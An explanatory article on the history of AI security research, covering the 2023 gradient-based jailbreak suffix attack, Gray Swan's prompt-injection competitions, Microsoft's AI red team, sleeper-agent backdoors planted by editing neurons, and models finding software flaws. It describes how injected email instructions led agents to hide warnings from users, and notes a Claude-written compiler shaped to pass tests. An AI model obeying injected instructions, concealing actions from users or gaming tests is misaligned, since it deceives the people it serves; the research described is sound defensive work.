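Companies train these models to refuse harmful requests. Users had found inputs that get around the refusals, called jailbreaks, mostly by trial and error. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Andy Zou was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon who also worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. His co-authors were Kolter, Fredrikson, Zifan Wang of the same nonprofit, and Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind.

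Words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so gradient attacks had worked badly on text. Earlier that year, Carlini and others had reported that they couldn't produce reliable ones.

The new attack leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a string of text after it. It rates each string by how likely the model is to start its reply by agreeing. The attack uses the gradient to find replacements within the string that might improve it. The gradient predicts the effect of large changes only roughly, and each replacement is a large change, so the attack tries a sample of these replacements on the model and keeps the best. It then repeats the process.

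An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was almost the same but considered only one position in the string at a time. The new attack considered all of them, which made a surprisingly large difference. In one test, the attacker had to make Vicuna, a small open model, produce an exact piece of harmful text. AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time, and the new attack succeeded 88% of the time.

The team also looked for strings that would work on many requests and several open models at once. They built each string on 25 requests and then tried it on others. On a small version of Meta's Llama 2, one string worked for 84% of the new requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. They then tried strings built on open models against commercial models whose workings they couldn't see, using 388 new requests:

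| Model | Complied when asked directly | Complied with at least one of the strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

In the last column, the attacker gets several tries. The best of the short strings, used alone, worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34.5% of requests to GPT-4. An attack counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, even if its answer would not have helped a criminal.

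Zou and colleagues suspected that the attacks worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. In 2016, Papernot and his co-authors had to train their own substitutes for the models they attacked, but Vicuna was already something like a substitute for ChatGPT, and anyone could download it.

The team shared its early results with four companies before publishing. They write in their paper that the best defences from a decade of work on image classifiers are "almost never used in practice", because they need too much computation, lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and usually stop only a narrow kind of attack. One of the three defences they cite as examples came from Kolter's group and another from Fredrikson's.

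The success rates in the table are for 2023 models and are no guide to current ones. Fredrikson recalls that in September 2024, skilled people could still jailbreak almost any model within about a day, and some open Chinese models within minutes. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the AI laboratories have since made their models substantially more robust. Attackers have also found another way to reach models, because many now work as agents that read web pages and email and act on a user's behalf.

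### Gray Swan and its competitions

Kolter and Fredrikson co-founded Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models before release for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. Fredrikson is its chief executive, Kolter is its chief technical adviser, and Zou works there too. Since September 2024 the company has run the Arena, a website where anyone can compete for prizes by attacking AI models.

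Kolter, Fredrikson and Zou have reported on two of the competitions with many co-authors, in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and in a paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
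| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the spring competition, participants tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in something it would read, which is called indirect prompt injection. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The organizers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. Most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries, and larger or more capable models weren't consistently safer.

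The later competition used only indirect attacks. Besides doing the harmful thing, the agent now had to give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent email. Hidden instructions in a marketing message lead the agent to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not evidence of whether agents had improved since the spring, because the tasks and the counting method had changed.

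Dziemian and colleagues use a threat model in which the attacker controls one piece of outside data, sees the whole conversation up to that point, and knows exactly which action to cause. The agent then gets a single turn. Real attackers usually know much less, so the researchers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn.

A competition only shows what its participants found, so this isn't an upper bound in Wong and Kolter's sense, which covers every permitted attack. A more skilled attacker with the same knowledge might have succeeded more often. Successes against each model also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the participants weren't running out of attacks. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 200 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

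In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou argued that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt to the model. Gray Swan therefore repeats the competition with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists five further rounds between early 2026 and August.

In October 2026, Gray Swan began its largest competition yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. The best attacker in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people can now do this work because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot.

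### Kolter at OpenAI

Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors and its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, and he now chairs the committee. Carnegie Mellon University said at the time that the committee was responsible for making recommendations on critical safety and security decisions. By September 2026, it had the final say on releasing new models, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026).

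Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, justified the appointment by citing Kolter's technical understanding of AI safety and robustness. Few directors could judge from experience whether a safeguard had been tested properly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the same committee that September and makes a broader case for such roles in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

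Kolter's roles overlap. *Zico Kolter*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences, lists the committee, Gray Swan and Bosch together. He oversees safety at OpenAI and co-founded Gray Swan, which OpenAI pays to test its models. OpenAI also helped sponsor the spring 2025 competition, and three of its employees co-wrote the 2026 paper, which compares OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. Gray Swan has a commercial reason to keep its clients happy, and Kolter may have to judge evidence that his company produced.

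OpenAI treats this kind of conflict as a problem when it deals with other outside testers. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes November 2026 protocols for four organizations that assess its models from inside the company. The protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Gray Swan isn't one of the four organizations. Christiano's statement also suggests a check on directors like himself and Kolter, since he asks the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

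The competitions have some protection of this kind. Participants saw the models under false names, and in spring 2025 British and American government institutes ruled on appeals. Both institutes also received the full data from the later competition. Anthropic's models did best both times, even though Google DeepMind was a sponsor the first time and had no employees among the authors the second time. The ranking therefore probably doesn't depend on which companies took part. These safeguards offer less protection in the private tests Gray Swan runs for AI laboratories, where participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

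### What each field supplied

Kolter's training in optimization shows most clearly in how the work frames its problems. The provable defence and the jailbreak search both start from the worst case among the inputs an attacker may choose. The defence limits how bad that case can be, while the search looks for an example of it. The 2023 team also treated its attack strings much as machine learning researchers treat models, building them on one set of requests and testing them on another. The team noticed that too many rounds of search made the strings transfer less well, a familiar sign of overfitting.

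Security research contributed the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge and the view that a working attack is a result in itself. It is less clear that Fredrikson brought these ideas to Kolter. Wong and Kolter had already rejected "security through obscurity" in 2017, citing defences that Carlini and Wagner had broken, so Kolter probably learned some of this from reading security papers. Carlini later co-authored a 2023 paper with Kolter and Fredrikson. Fredrikson had by then moved toward machine learning, publishing a provable defence in 2021.

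The Arena offers prizes for breaking things, a long-familiar practice in software security, and ranks models by average success rate, as on a machine learning benchmark. As in the NIPS competition, the average can hide serious weaknesses. In the spring of 2025, participants repeatedly broke every model, including those at the top of the ranking.

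## Microsoft's AI red team and the practitioners it came from

Microsoft has attacked its own models since the late 2010s, whereas Gray Swan tests other companies' models. Microsoft's team grew out of its security organisation. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Hyrum Anderson, the two people most closely associated with the team, had used machine learning to catch attackers before studying how machine learning itself could be attacked. The Cagliari group had taken a similar path at a university.

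### Two careers and one founding

Siva Kumar has two master's degrees from Carnegie Mellon, according to InfoconDB's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*. According to The Org's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*, he also used machine learning to analyse malware at CERT, a computer security centre at the university, and helped teach a course on wireless network security. He joined Microsoft in August 2012. One of his patents there covers detecting "lateral movement", in which an intruder moves from one computer to others on the same network. His biographies mention no doctorate, so the rule for classifying careers doesn't quite fit him, but he is best counted as mixed because his early work combined the two fields.

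Anderson counts as ML-trained because his doctorate, from the University of Washington, was in electrical engineering with an emphasis on signal processing and machine learning. He then spent most of his career in security. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) lists research posts at two government-funded laboratories and at the security companies Mandiant and Endgame. He joined Microsoft in 2020 and left in 2022 for Robust Intelligence, a start-up that Cisco later bought. He and Siva Kumar wrote *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, a book about attacks on AI.

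Separate biographies credit Siva Kumar and Anderson with founding the red team. In a column for SC Media, Siva Kumar writes that he founded it in 2018, although an article from ABES, a Brazilian software industry association, gives 2019. Cisco's *Hyrum Anderson* names Anderson as the founder and as chair of the team's governing board, but he joined Microsoft too late to have founded it in either year. The Foresight Institute's *Hyrum Anderson* credits him with organizing the team and overseeing its first exercises on AI systems in real use. Probably Siva Kumar started the team and Anderson turned it into a regular operation. In February 2020, Siva Kumar credited Facebook with the first AI red team in industry and called the practice unexplored elsewhere, which suggests that his own team had not yet done much attacking.

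Later members came from more varied backgrounds. Amanda Minnich had classified malware with machine learning and traced election interference on Twitter, according to SC Media's *Amanda Minnich*. Daniel Jones, a mathematician, had worked as a data scientist in finance and pharmaceuticals, according to Microsoft's *Daniel Jones*.

### Twenty-eight organisations

The team needed to know what other companies were already doing before it could help them. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees. Ten were cybersecurity companies, five worked in healthcare and four were government bodies. The interviewers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation. In some small organisations, these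 were the same person.

Three government bodies gave no clear answer on whether they secured their models. Of the other 25 organisations, 22 said they lacked the right tools. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, probably by adding the three unclear answers. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst explained, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box."

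The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most:

| Attack | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
| Stealing a model by copying its behaviour | 6 |
| Reconstructing private training data from a model | 4 |
| Hiding a backdoor in a model | 4 |
| Finding out whether a person's record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

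The votes add up to 29, although each organisation had only one, so at least one figure is slightly wrong. Even so, the ranking differs greatly from the research literature, where evasion dominated. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that people feared poisoning because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones.

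Many security analysts assumed that free machine learning software from Google or Facebook could already resist attack, because large companies normally test the code they release. Some organisations that rented models from a cloud provider expected the provider to make the models robust.

The sample left out start-ups and leaned towards fields where security was already a concern, so the wider situation may have been worse. The interviewers also worked for a company that sells both cloud models and security products.

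### Extending the Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft had faced a similar problem with ordinary software. In July 2001, the Code Red worm spread through its web server because of an error in a single line of code. The following January, the company stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and paired its security experts with developers. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security practices for each stage of building a program, grew out of this work. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, though other changes to Windows may explain part of the fall.

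They proposed extending the SDL to models and listed what was missing at each stage:

| Stage | Practice for ordinary software | Gap for models |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A shared catalogue of attacks | Attacks are scattered across research papers |
| Development | Tools that find bugs in code without running it | Libraries such as CleverHans test a working model, but little exists for checking its code |
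| Development | Logs of important events, which security staff monitor | Security staff can't see what a model is doing |
| Preparing for release | Automatic security tests on every new version, and red teaming | Few organisations do either |
| Under attack | Numbered and scored flaws, forensics and patches | No agreed way to score a flaw, gather evidence or check a repair |

The SDL accepts partial protection, whereas Kolter sought a proof. For example, its rules forbid using an outdated random-number function to generate secrets but allow using it to number a computer's processes, where a predictable number does little harm. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought advice for machine learning could start the same way, with examples of good and bad code graded by how much damage a mistake would cause.

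Incident response was the hardest part to transfer. When ransomware infects a computer, responders identify the machines connected to it and take them off the network, but switching off a model can break other systems that use its predictions. Microsoft could withdraw Tay, but withdrawing a model that runs on customers' own devices is much harder. Patching is also uncertain. Retraining changes the whole model, so the new version may perform worse on ordinary inputs, and the old attack may still work because adversarial examples transfer between models.

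### The threat matrix and other tools

In October 2020, Microsoft, the American nonprofit MITRE and several other organisations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar* credits Siva Kumar with founding it. The matrix was modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, which describes each technique, the groups known to use it and ways to detect it. The new matrix arranged techniques by the stage of an attack and listed ordinary break-ins alongside evasion and poisoning. This made sense to security analysts, who count copying a model with a stolen password as model theft. MITRE took over the matrix and renamed it ATLAS in 2021.

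The group also automated its attacks. In 2021 it released Counterfit, a single program that runs published attacks against a model. PyRIT followed in 2024 and does similar work on systems that generate text and images. Siva Kumar, Anderson and others also patented a method of recognizing an attack on a hosted model from the model's inputs and outputs. Patent Leaderboard's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar* lists this patent alongside his older one for detecting intruders on a network.

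According to a Microsoft feature on its AI red team, the team passes each problem it finds to a separate measurement team, which works out how serious it is, and other groups then deal with it. This resembles ordinary security practice, where the people who break into a system rarely repair it.

### Engineers who know one field

The SDL proposal needs developers and security staff to work on a model together. Later studies suggest that many of them had hardly met.

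For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning. Only one had ever put a defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks. One participant considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Another, who worked for a defence contractor, encountered such attacks regularly and was the only one with colleagues who specialized in machine learning security.

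Mink and colleagues attribute this mainly to what employers and universities ask for. Participants learned what their projects, compliance courses or degrees required, which almost never included adversarial machine learning. Their compulsory security training covered passwords and phishing. Three had encountered adversarial machine learning at university, but none of them could describe a defence in detail. The participants were mostly young men, and freelancers may differ from other engineers, so the study is better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common they are.

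For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse, Biggio and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, most of whom had doctorates, and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attack might happen. Participants were more confused about attacks on models than unaware of them. They often mixed these attacks with ordinary security problems, for example by moving from evasion to cryptographic keys in the same sentence.

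These engineers had a wider view than most researchers in one respect, because they drew whole workflows, sometimes containing several models, whereas academic papers usually attack a single model in isolation. All of them worked at companies with fewer than 200 employees, because two multinationals had refused to take part after assessing the risk. The paper's date for the interviews is 2019, but the pandemic forced them online, so they probably took place in 2020.

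Neither study compared people from the two fields directly. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, tried to do so with an online survey of 12 professionals. People with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, and the link was statistically significant for both education (p = 0.017) and work experience (p = 0.035). The links for a background in machine learning were not significant (p = 0.056 for education and 0.101 for work experience).

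These numbers are weak evidence. Ten of the 12 had worked with machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with. The researchers ran six such tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests would leave only a link with privacy. They also recruited partly at a conference for women in cybersecurity. Even if the link is real, people who worry about attackers may be more likely to choose security as a career.

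Kakkad and colleagues also gave 15 students, most of them security specialists, two puzzles. In the harder one, the student poisons a bakery's chatbot until it no longer recognizes an order for the bestselling cookie. Afterwards, more of the students thought machine learning and security were related. Such puzzles are a common way to learn security, but only one student had come across adversarial machine learning in one before.

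### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Engineers who ignore these attacks may be making a sensible choice if nobody is using them. Anderson and five others, from two universities and three companies, made a version of this argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022), after he had left Microsoft. They argue that actual attackers mostly get past learned systems by guesswork and simple tricks, and that researchers have been studying something else.

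Part of their evidence comes from companies. At Facebook, the model is only one part of the system a spammer faces. The spammer may not find out whether a post was blocked, when or why, so the usual research setting, in which an attacker submits many slightly different versions and observes the outputs, doesn't apply. At a security company, they examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector and found no evidence of adversarial examples.

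They also read all 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences that appeared at the four main security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% were about computer vision and 80% used benchmarks. By then, habits that security people had once criticized in machine learning research were common at their own conferences.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made the economic argument. Cybercrime is a business, he argued, and calculating an adversarial example is cheap compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no telltale pattern in common. Since plenty of ordinary attacks already got past detectors, Berlin saw no reason to prioritize adversarial examples.

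An earlier study from inside Microsoft had reached much the same view. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) studied a deployed product with millions of users, to which they had full access. Their team included specialists in both machine learning theory and systems security. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. Even attackers with complete knowledge of the system seldom succeeded on the first try, so the team suggested locking out users who send several suspicious inputs in a row. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, work factor, which means making an attack take more effort than it is worth.

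The usual reply, which Apruzzese and colleagues report fairly, is that security has to prepare for attackers who do not exist yet. Nobody can rule out that a more capable attacker will target these models, and a defence that relies on attackers not bothering is a form of security through obscurity.

The phishing evidence might also miss successful adversarial examples, because a page that made the detector confident it was harmless might never have reached the set of confusing pages. Some attackers have targeted the model itself, too. Mink and colleagues list the poisoning of VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and the evasion of face recognition at the Chinese payments company Ant Group.

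Attacks can also become easier to carry out. Kolter and Fredrikson's team needed gradients to find its jailbreak strings, but anyone could then paste one into a chatbot without calculating anything. The objection is therefore stronger as advice to a company with a limited budget than as a criticism of worst-case research, which aims to find attacks before they become easy. Apruzzese and colleagues ask for threat models that cover the whole system and state what an attack would cost, which is compatible with both the advice and the research.

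### Lessons from 100 products

The team began by looking for traditional security flaws and ways to evade classifiers, but chatbots changed its work because they can do harm even when nobody is attacking them, for example by giving bad advice to someone in distress. "If you take only the security mindset, that may not be sufficient," Siva Kumar said in a 2023 WIRED article. The team therefore began to act as ordinary users as well as attackers. That year, Microsoft committed to independent red teaming of all its high-risk AI systems before release, according to a company post for security professionals.

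In January 2025 the team published eight lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. Several support the practitioners' side of the argument over gradients:

- **Start with what the system can do and where people will use it.** A model too weak to read coded text can't obey an instruction hidden in it, and the same model may be harmless in a writing aid but dangerous in a medical service.
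- **Simple attacks often work as well as gradient-based ones.** The report cites Apruzzese and colleagues here. In one test, a model that could read images produced harmful content after the testers wrote their instructions on the picture.
- **Red teaming is different from benchmarking.** A benchmark measures harms that someone has already defined, while a red team can find new ones.
- **Old flaws still matter.** One video-processing service used an outdated component, through which an attacker could have reached the company's internal systems.

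According to the report, automation lets a team try far more attacks, but people still have to judge the results, especially in unfamiliar languages and specialist subjects. The report also describes harms such as biased images as common but hard to measure, since the same request can give a different result each time. Its final lesson is that the work never ends, and that the realistic aim is to raise the cost of an attack.

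These lessons come from the team's experience rather than a controlled comparison. A team that mostly tries simple attacks will mostly find simple weaknesses, so the report can't establish how much gradient-based attacks would have added.

Other critics doubt the practice itself. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed cases from industry and found little agreement on what AI red teaming means or how it relates to red teaming in cybersecurity. They accept that it can be useful, but argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk is close to "security theater". Microsoft's pledge is open to this criticism, because a promise to red-team a product doesn't commit the company to a level of effort or define what result would stop a release.

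In July 2026 the team started to look outside the company for help. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, announced the External Red Team Alliance, which funds 18 university laboratories on six continents and recruits specialists to join the testing. He argued that no internal team has all the languages and specialist knowledge the work now needs. The money comes without conditions, but the sums are small. Two groups that are not traditional security laboratories each received $25,000. One, at the University of Washington, studies safety as a social as well as a technical problem (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and the other, at New York University, researches language models (NYU, 2026).

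Some of the gaps from 2020 have begun to close. Siva Kumar and his co-authors asked that year whether investigators of an attack should examine the model file itself. By May 2026, the red team had tools for detecting compromised models, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes plans to build on them with the American government. That November, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that an attacker could plant hidden behaviour in a capable AI agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, and that leading AI agents could find the edits by inspecting the model's weights. The company's threat intelligence group, which usually studies hackers and malware, published the work on its security blog.

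## Security research at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began as AI laboratories and, unlike Microsoft, had no long-established security organisation to build on. They have hired security researchers from universities, the armed forces and, increasingly, each other.

### The groups and whom they hired

Anthropic's best-known security group is its Frontier Red Team. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the team tests models to find the full extent of their abilities and gives the evidence to people who decide on national security and policy. It mostly studies what an attacker could do with a model that works well, while Microsoft's red team mostly looks for ways a product can go wrong.

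Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does a wide range of work. In 2025 it let the company's model, Claude, run a small shop in the office for about a month, and Anthropic also published its tests of whether models could attack networks of dozens of computers. Heaton writes in an undated call for recruits, *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, that the team belongs to both the policy and research sides of the company. The team wanted people to build tests for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to how dangerous a model is.

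Logan Graham, a former technology adviser to the British prime minister, leads the team. Newton Cheng leads its work on the misuse of models for cyberattacks, according to MATS's *Newton Cheng*. Keane Lucas was a cyberspace operations officer in the US Air Force and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon on using machine learning to detect malware, according to InfoconDB's *Keane Lucas*. His background is best counted as a mix of security and machine learning.

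Mikel Rodriguez leads research in Google DeepMind's Frontier & AGI Security Group, according to his website in February 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI as capable as people across most tasks. Rodriguez has a doctorate in computer vision, so he counts as ML-trained. He moved into security at MITRE, where he built the US Defense Department's AI red team and co-created ATLAS, an attack catalogue that grew out of Microsoft's threat matrix.

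Matthew Jagielski, by contrast, counts as security-trained, although the earliest paper he lists is already about poisoning a learned model. He did his doctorate in a network and systems security laboratory at Northeastern University, where one of his supervisors was Cristina Nita-Rotaru, Papernot's co-chair at IEEE S&P. Jagielski writes in *Matthew Jagielski* that at the end of 2023 he was at DeepMind on a team led by Andreas Terzis, working on what models memorize and how attackers can poison or copy them.

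OpenAI's security researchers are harder to place in a named group, and their affiliations are known mostly from papers and talks. A UMass Amherst seminar list for March 2025 includes two of them as speakers. Xiangyu Qi argued that safety training should affect more than the first few words of a model's answer, which would help against jailbreak strings that push a model to start by agreeing. Om Thakkar spoke about speech models that leak private data. Kai Xiao, who was at OpenAI in October 2025, studied under Mądry at MIT and counts as ML-trained.

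Milad Nasr has worked for all three laboratories, moving from Google DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic in under twelve months. He counts as security-trained because he was in an internet security and privacy group as a student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to his old home page, *Milad Nasr*. The 2023 jailbreak paper with Kolter and Fredrikson lists his employer as Google DeepMind, and he was still at Google when he spoke at the Amherst seminar in April 2025. He was at OpenAI by that October, according to the title page of *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The following April he co-wrote a report by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

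Terzis seems to have made a similar move. He was at Google DeepMind in October 2025, and six months later he was listed as a contributor to the same Anthropic report. Dave Orr, who runs Anthropic's safeguards, also came from DeepMind, where he was a director of engineering.

Many of these people had worked together long before. Carlini, Jagielski, Erlingsson and Florian Tramèr co-wrote a 2021 paper on extracting training data from language models, as did Eric Wallace, who later joined OpenAI. When one of them changes employer, the others probably hear about it first-hand, which may help explain why they move so easily.

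### Why Carlini left Google DeepMind

Nicholas Carlini announced on 5 March 2025 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years. The announcement is a shortened version of a document he had sent to colleagues, and it is based on two beliefs about publication.

Carlini argues that research on security and on the flaws of machine learning should be open by default, because there is so much left to learn and so little time that researchers have to be able to learn from one another. He also argues that scientific papers should exist to communicate scientific results. He wants them written for scientists, without promotional exaggeration or legalistic hedging, which means accepting that what is true may differ from "what we wish were true".

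In his view, DeepMind's leadership shared neither belief. Getting a paper approved had become considerably harder since 2018, and he dates much of the change to Google Brain's merger with DeepMind. Outsiders might not have noticed because his papers kept appearing, but he says this was only because he was willing to force them through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed senior leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

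He kept the details of his complaints private, so there is no public example of a paper that DeepMind delayed or changed. DeepMind doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

A month later, the *Financial Times* reported on DeepMind's publication rules, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* summarizes the report as saying that managers had delayed some papers by up to six months and refused others. These included papers with sensitive details of Gemini, DeepMind's main model, and comparisons that made it look bad. DeepMind had also blocked some papers that exposed weaknesses in other companies' AI, to avoid seeming hostile. The company answered that it still shared a great deal of research, but acknowledged that the policy had changed.

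The summaries support Carlini's general claim that approval had become harder, but neither mentions him, so they can't confirm that DeepMind treated his own papers badly. The reported ban on exposing other companies' weaknesses would have directly affected his kind of research. Part of the policy has an ordinary business justification, since a paper describing how Gemini works would help Google's competitors. That argument is much weaker for a paper about an attack that works on everyone's models.

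Carlini spent several months choosing between joining Anthropic and starting a security nonprofit, for which he had several possible funders and had worked out many of the practical details. He also briefly considered a university post.

He chose Anthropic mainly because it trains large models. He studies their security, and at a company that builds them he might influence their design before anyone uses them. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people on theirs, which is most of what a professor or the head of a nonprofit does. Finally, he could easily undo the decision. If Anthropic turned out badly, he could leave after two months and harm nobody else, whereas a nonprofit would need at least two or three years to justify its donors' money.

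Although he was leaving one large AI company for another, he argued that what matters is what the people in a company want and what its procedures make easy, since companies themselves don't want anything. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic staff, from the founders to junior researchers. As he understood it, the company kept its training methods and products to itself but published its safety research, because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He also said that nobody should trust a company completely.

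In a side note he admits to having received "some special treatment" and says he doesn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. His move therefore shows that a very well-known researcher could bargain for the freedom to publish, but it is weak evidence about what Anthropic allowed everyone else.

He had committed himself for only a year. In December 2026, twenty-one months later, he was still publishing from Anthropic.

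### What he has done since

Nicholas Carlini's short MATS biography describes his subject as what bad things people could "do with, or do to, language models". He had spent most of his career on what people could do to models, and he continued that work in October 2025, when he, Nasr and a dozen others broke twelve defences of language models. At Anthropic he has increasingly worked on the harm people could do with them.

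In November 2025 Carlini published an essay on misuse. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from it about blackmail in *12 posts tagged “nicholas-carlini”*. Criminals who break into computers usually attack every victim the same way, by encrypting the files and demanding a ransom. Carlini expects them to have a language model read the files instead. The model could then write each victim a different blackmail letter, about an affair, for example, or a lie on a job application.

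The following February, Carlini had many copies of Claude work in parallel to write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the result and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Lattner also noticed that some of the design seemed intended to pass tests rather than solve the general problem, a flaw similar to the one Carlini had been finding in other people's defences since 2016.

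His work also took him into a political dispute set off by a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that took Anthropic models offline. Willison relayed an Axios report that Carlini, Graham and Orr were to meet the Commerce Department in Washington that day. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic had ever properly dealt with the kind of attack that Carlini, Kolter and Fredrikson published in 2023, and thought Anthropic's newer filters were at least relevant to it.

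### From attacking models to attacking software with them

Carlini could use gradient descent to find a neural network's failures, but compiled software had no equivalent method. Fuzzing, which automatically tests software with random inputs, finds many crashes but misses a lot. Language models have changed this because they can read code, predict where it might fail and run it to check.

The most detailed account of the method is by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, which tests a model that Anthropic considered too good at computer security to release generally. The procedure is simple:

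1. Put the program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet.
2. Ask the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a serious flaw.
3. Give each promising file to a separate copy of the model and ask it to find a vulnerability. The copy reads the code, tests its guesses by running the program, and writes a report if it finds something.
4. Ask another copy whether the reported flaw is real and important.
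5. Have human specialists check the most serious reports before telling the people who maintain the software.

The third step works best when a guess can be checked automatically. For memory errors, a tool can detect when a running program accesses memory it shouldn't. This gives the model a yes or no on each attempt and keeps convincing but false reports from misleading the researchers. All 112 bugs that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, reported in the Firefox browser were real. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek made much the same argument about attacks on software, saying that an attempt either works or doesn't and that a model can keep trying indefinitely.

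Anthropic's models improved quickly at security work. Before Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the Frontier Red Team used it to find more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, and a person checked each one, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). But Opus 4.6 could rarely turn a flaw into a working attack. In one experiment on Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. The Opus 4.6 attacks also worked only in a test version of the browser. According to Anthropic, the team had removed that version's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage such attacks can do.

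Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The thousand runs that produced it and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total. The model also used return-oriented programming, the subject of Carlini's 2014 paper with Wagner, in an attack it wrote against another operating system.

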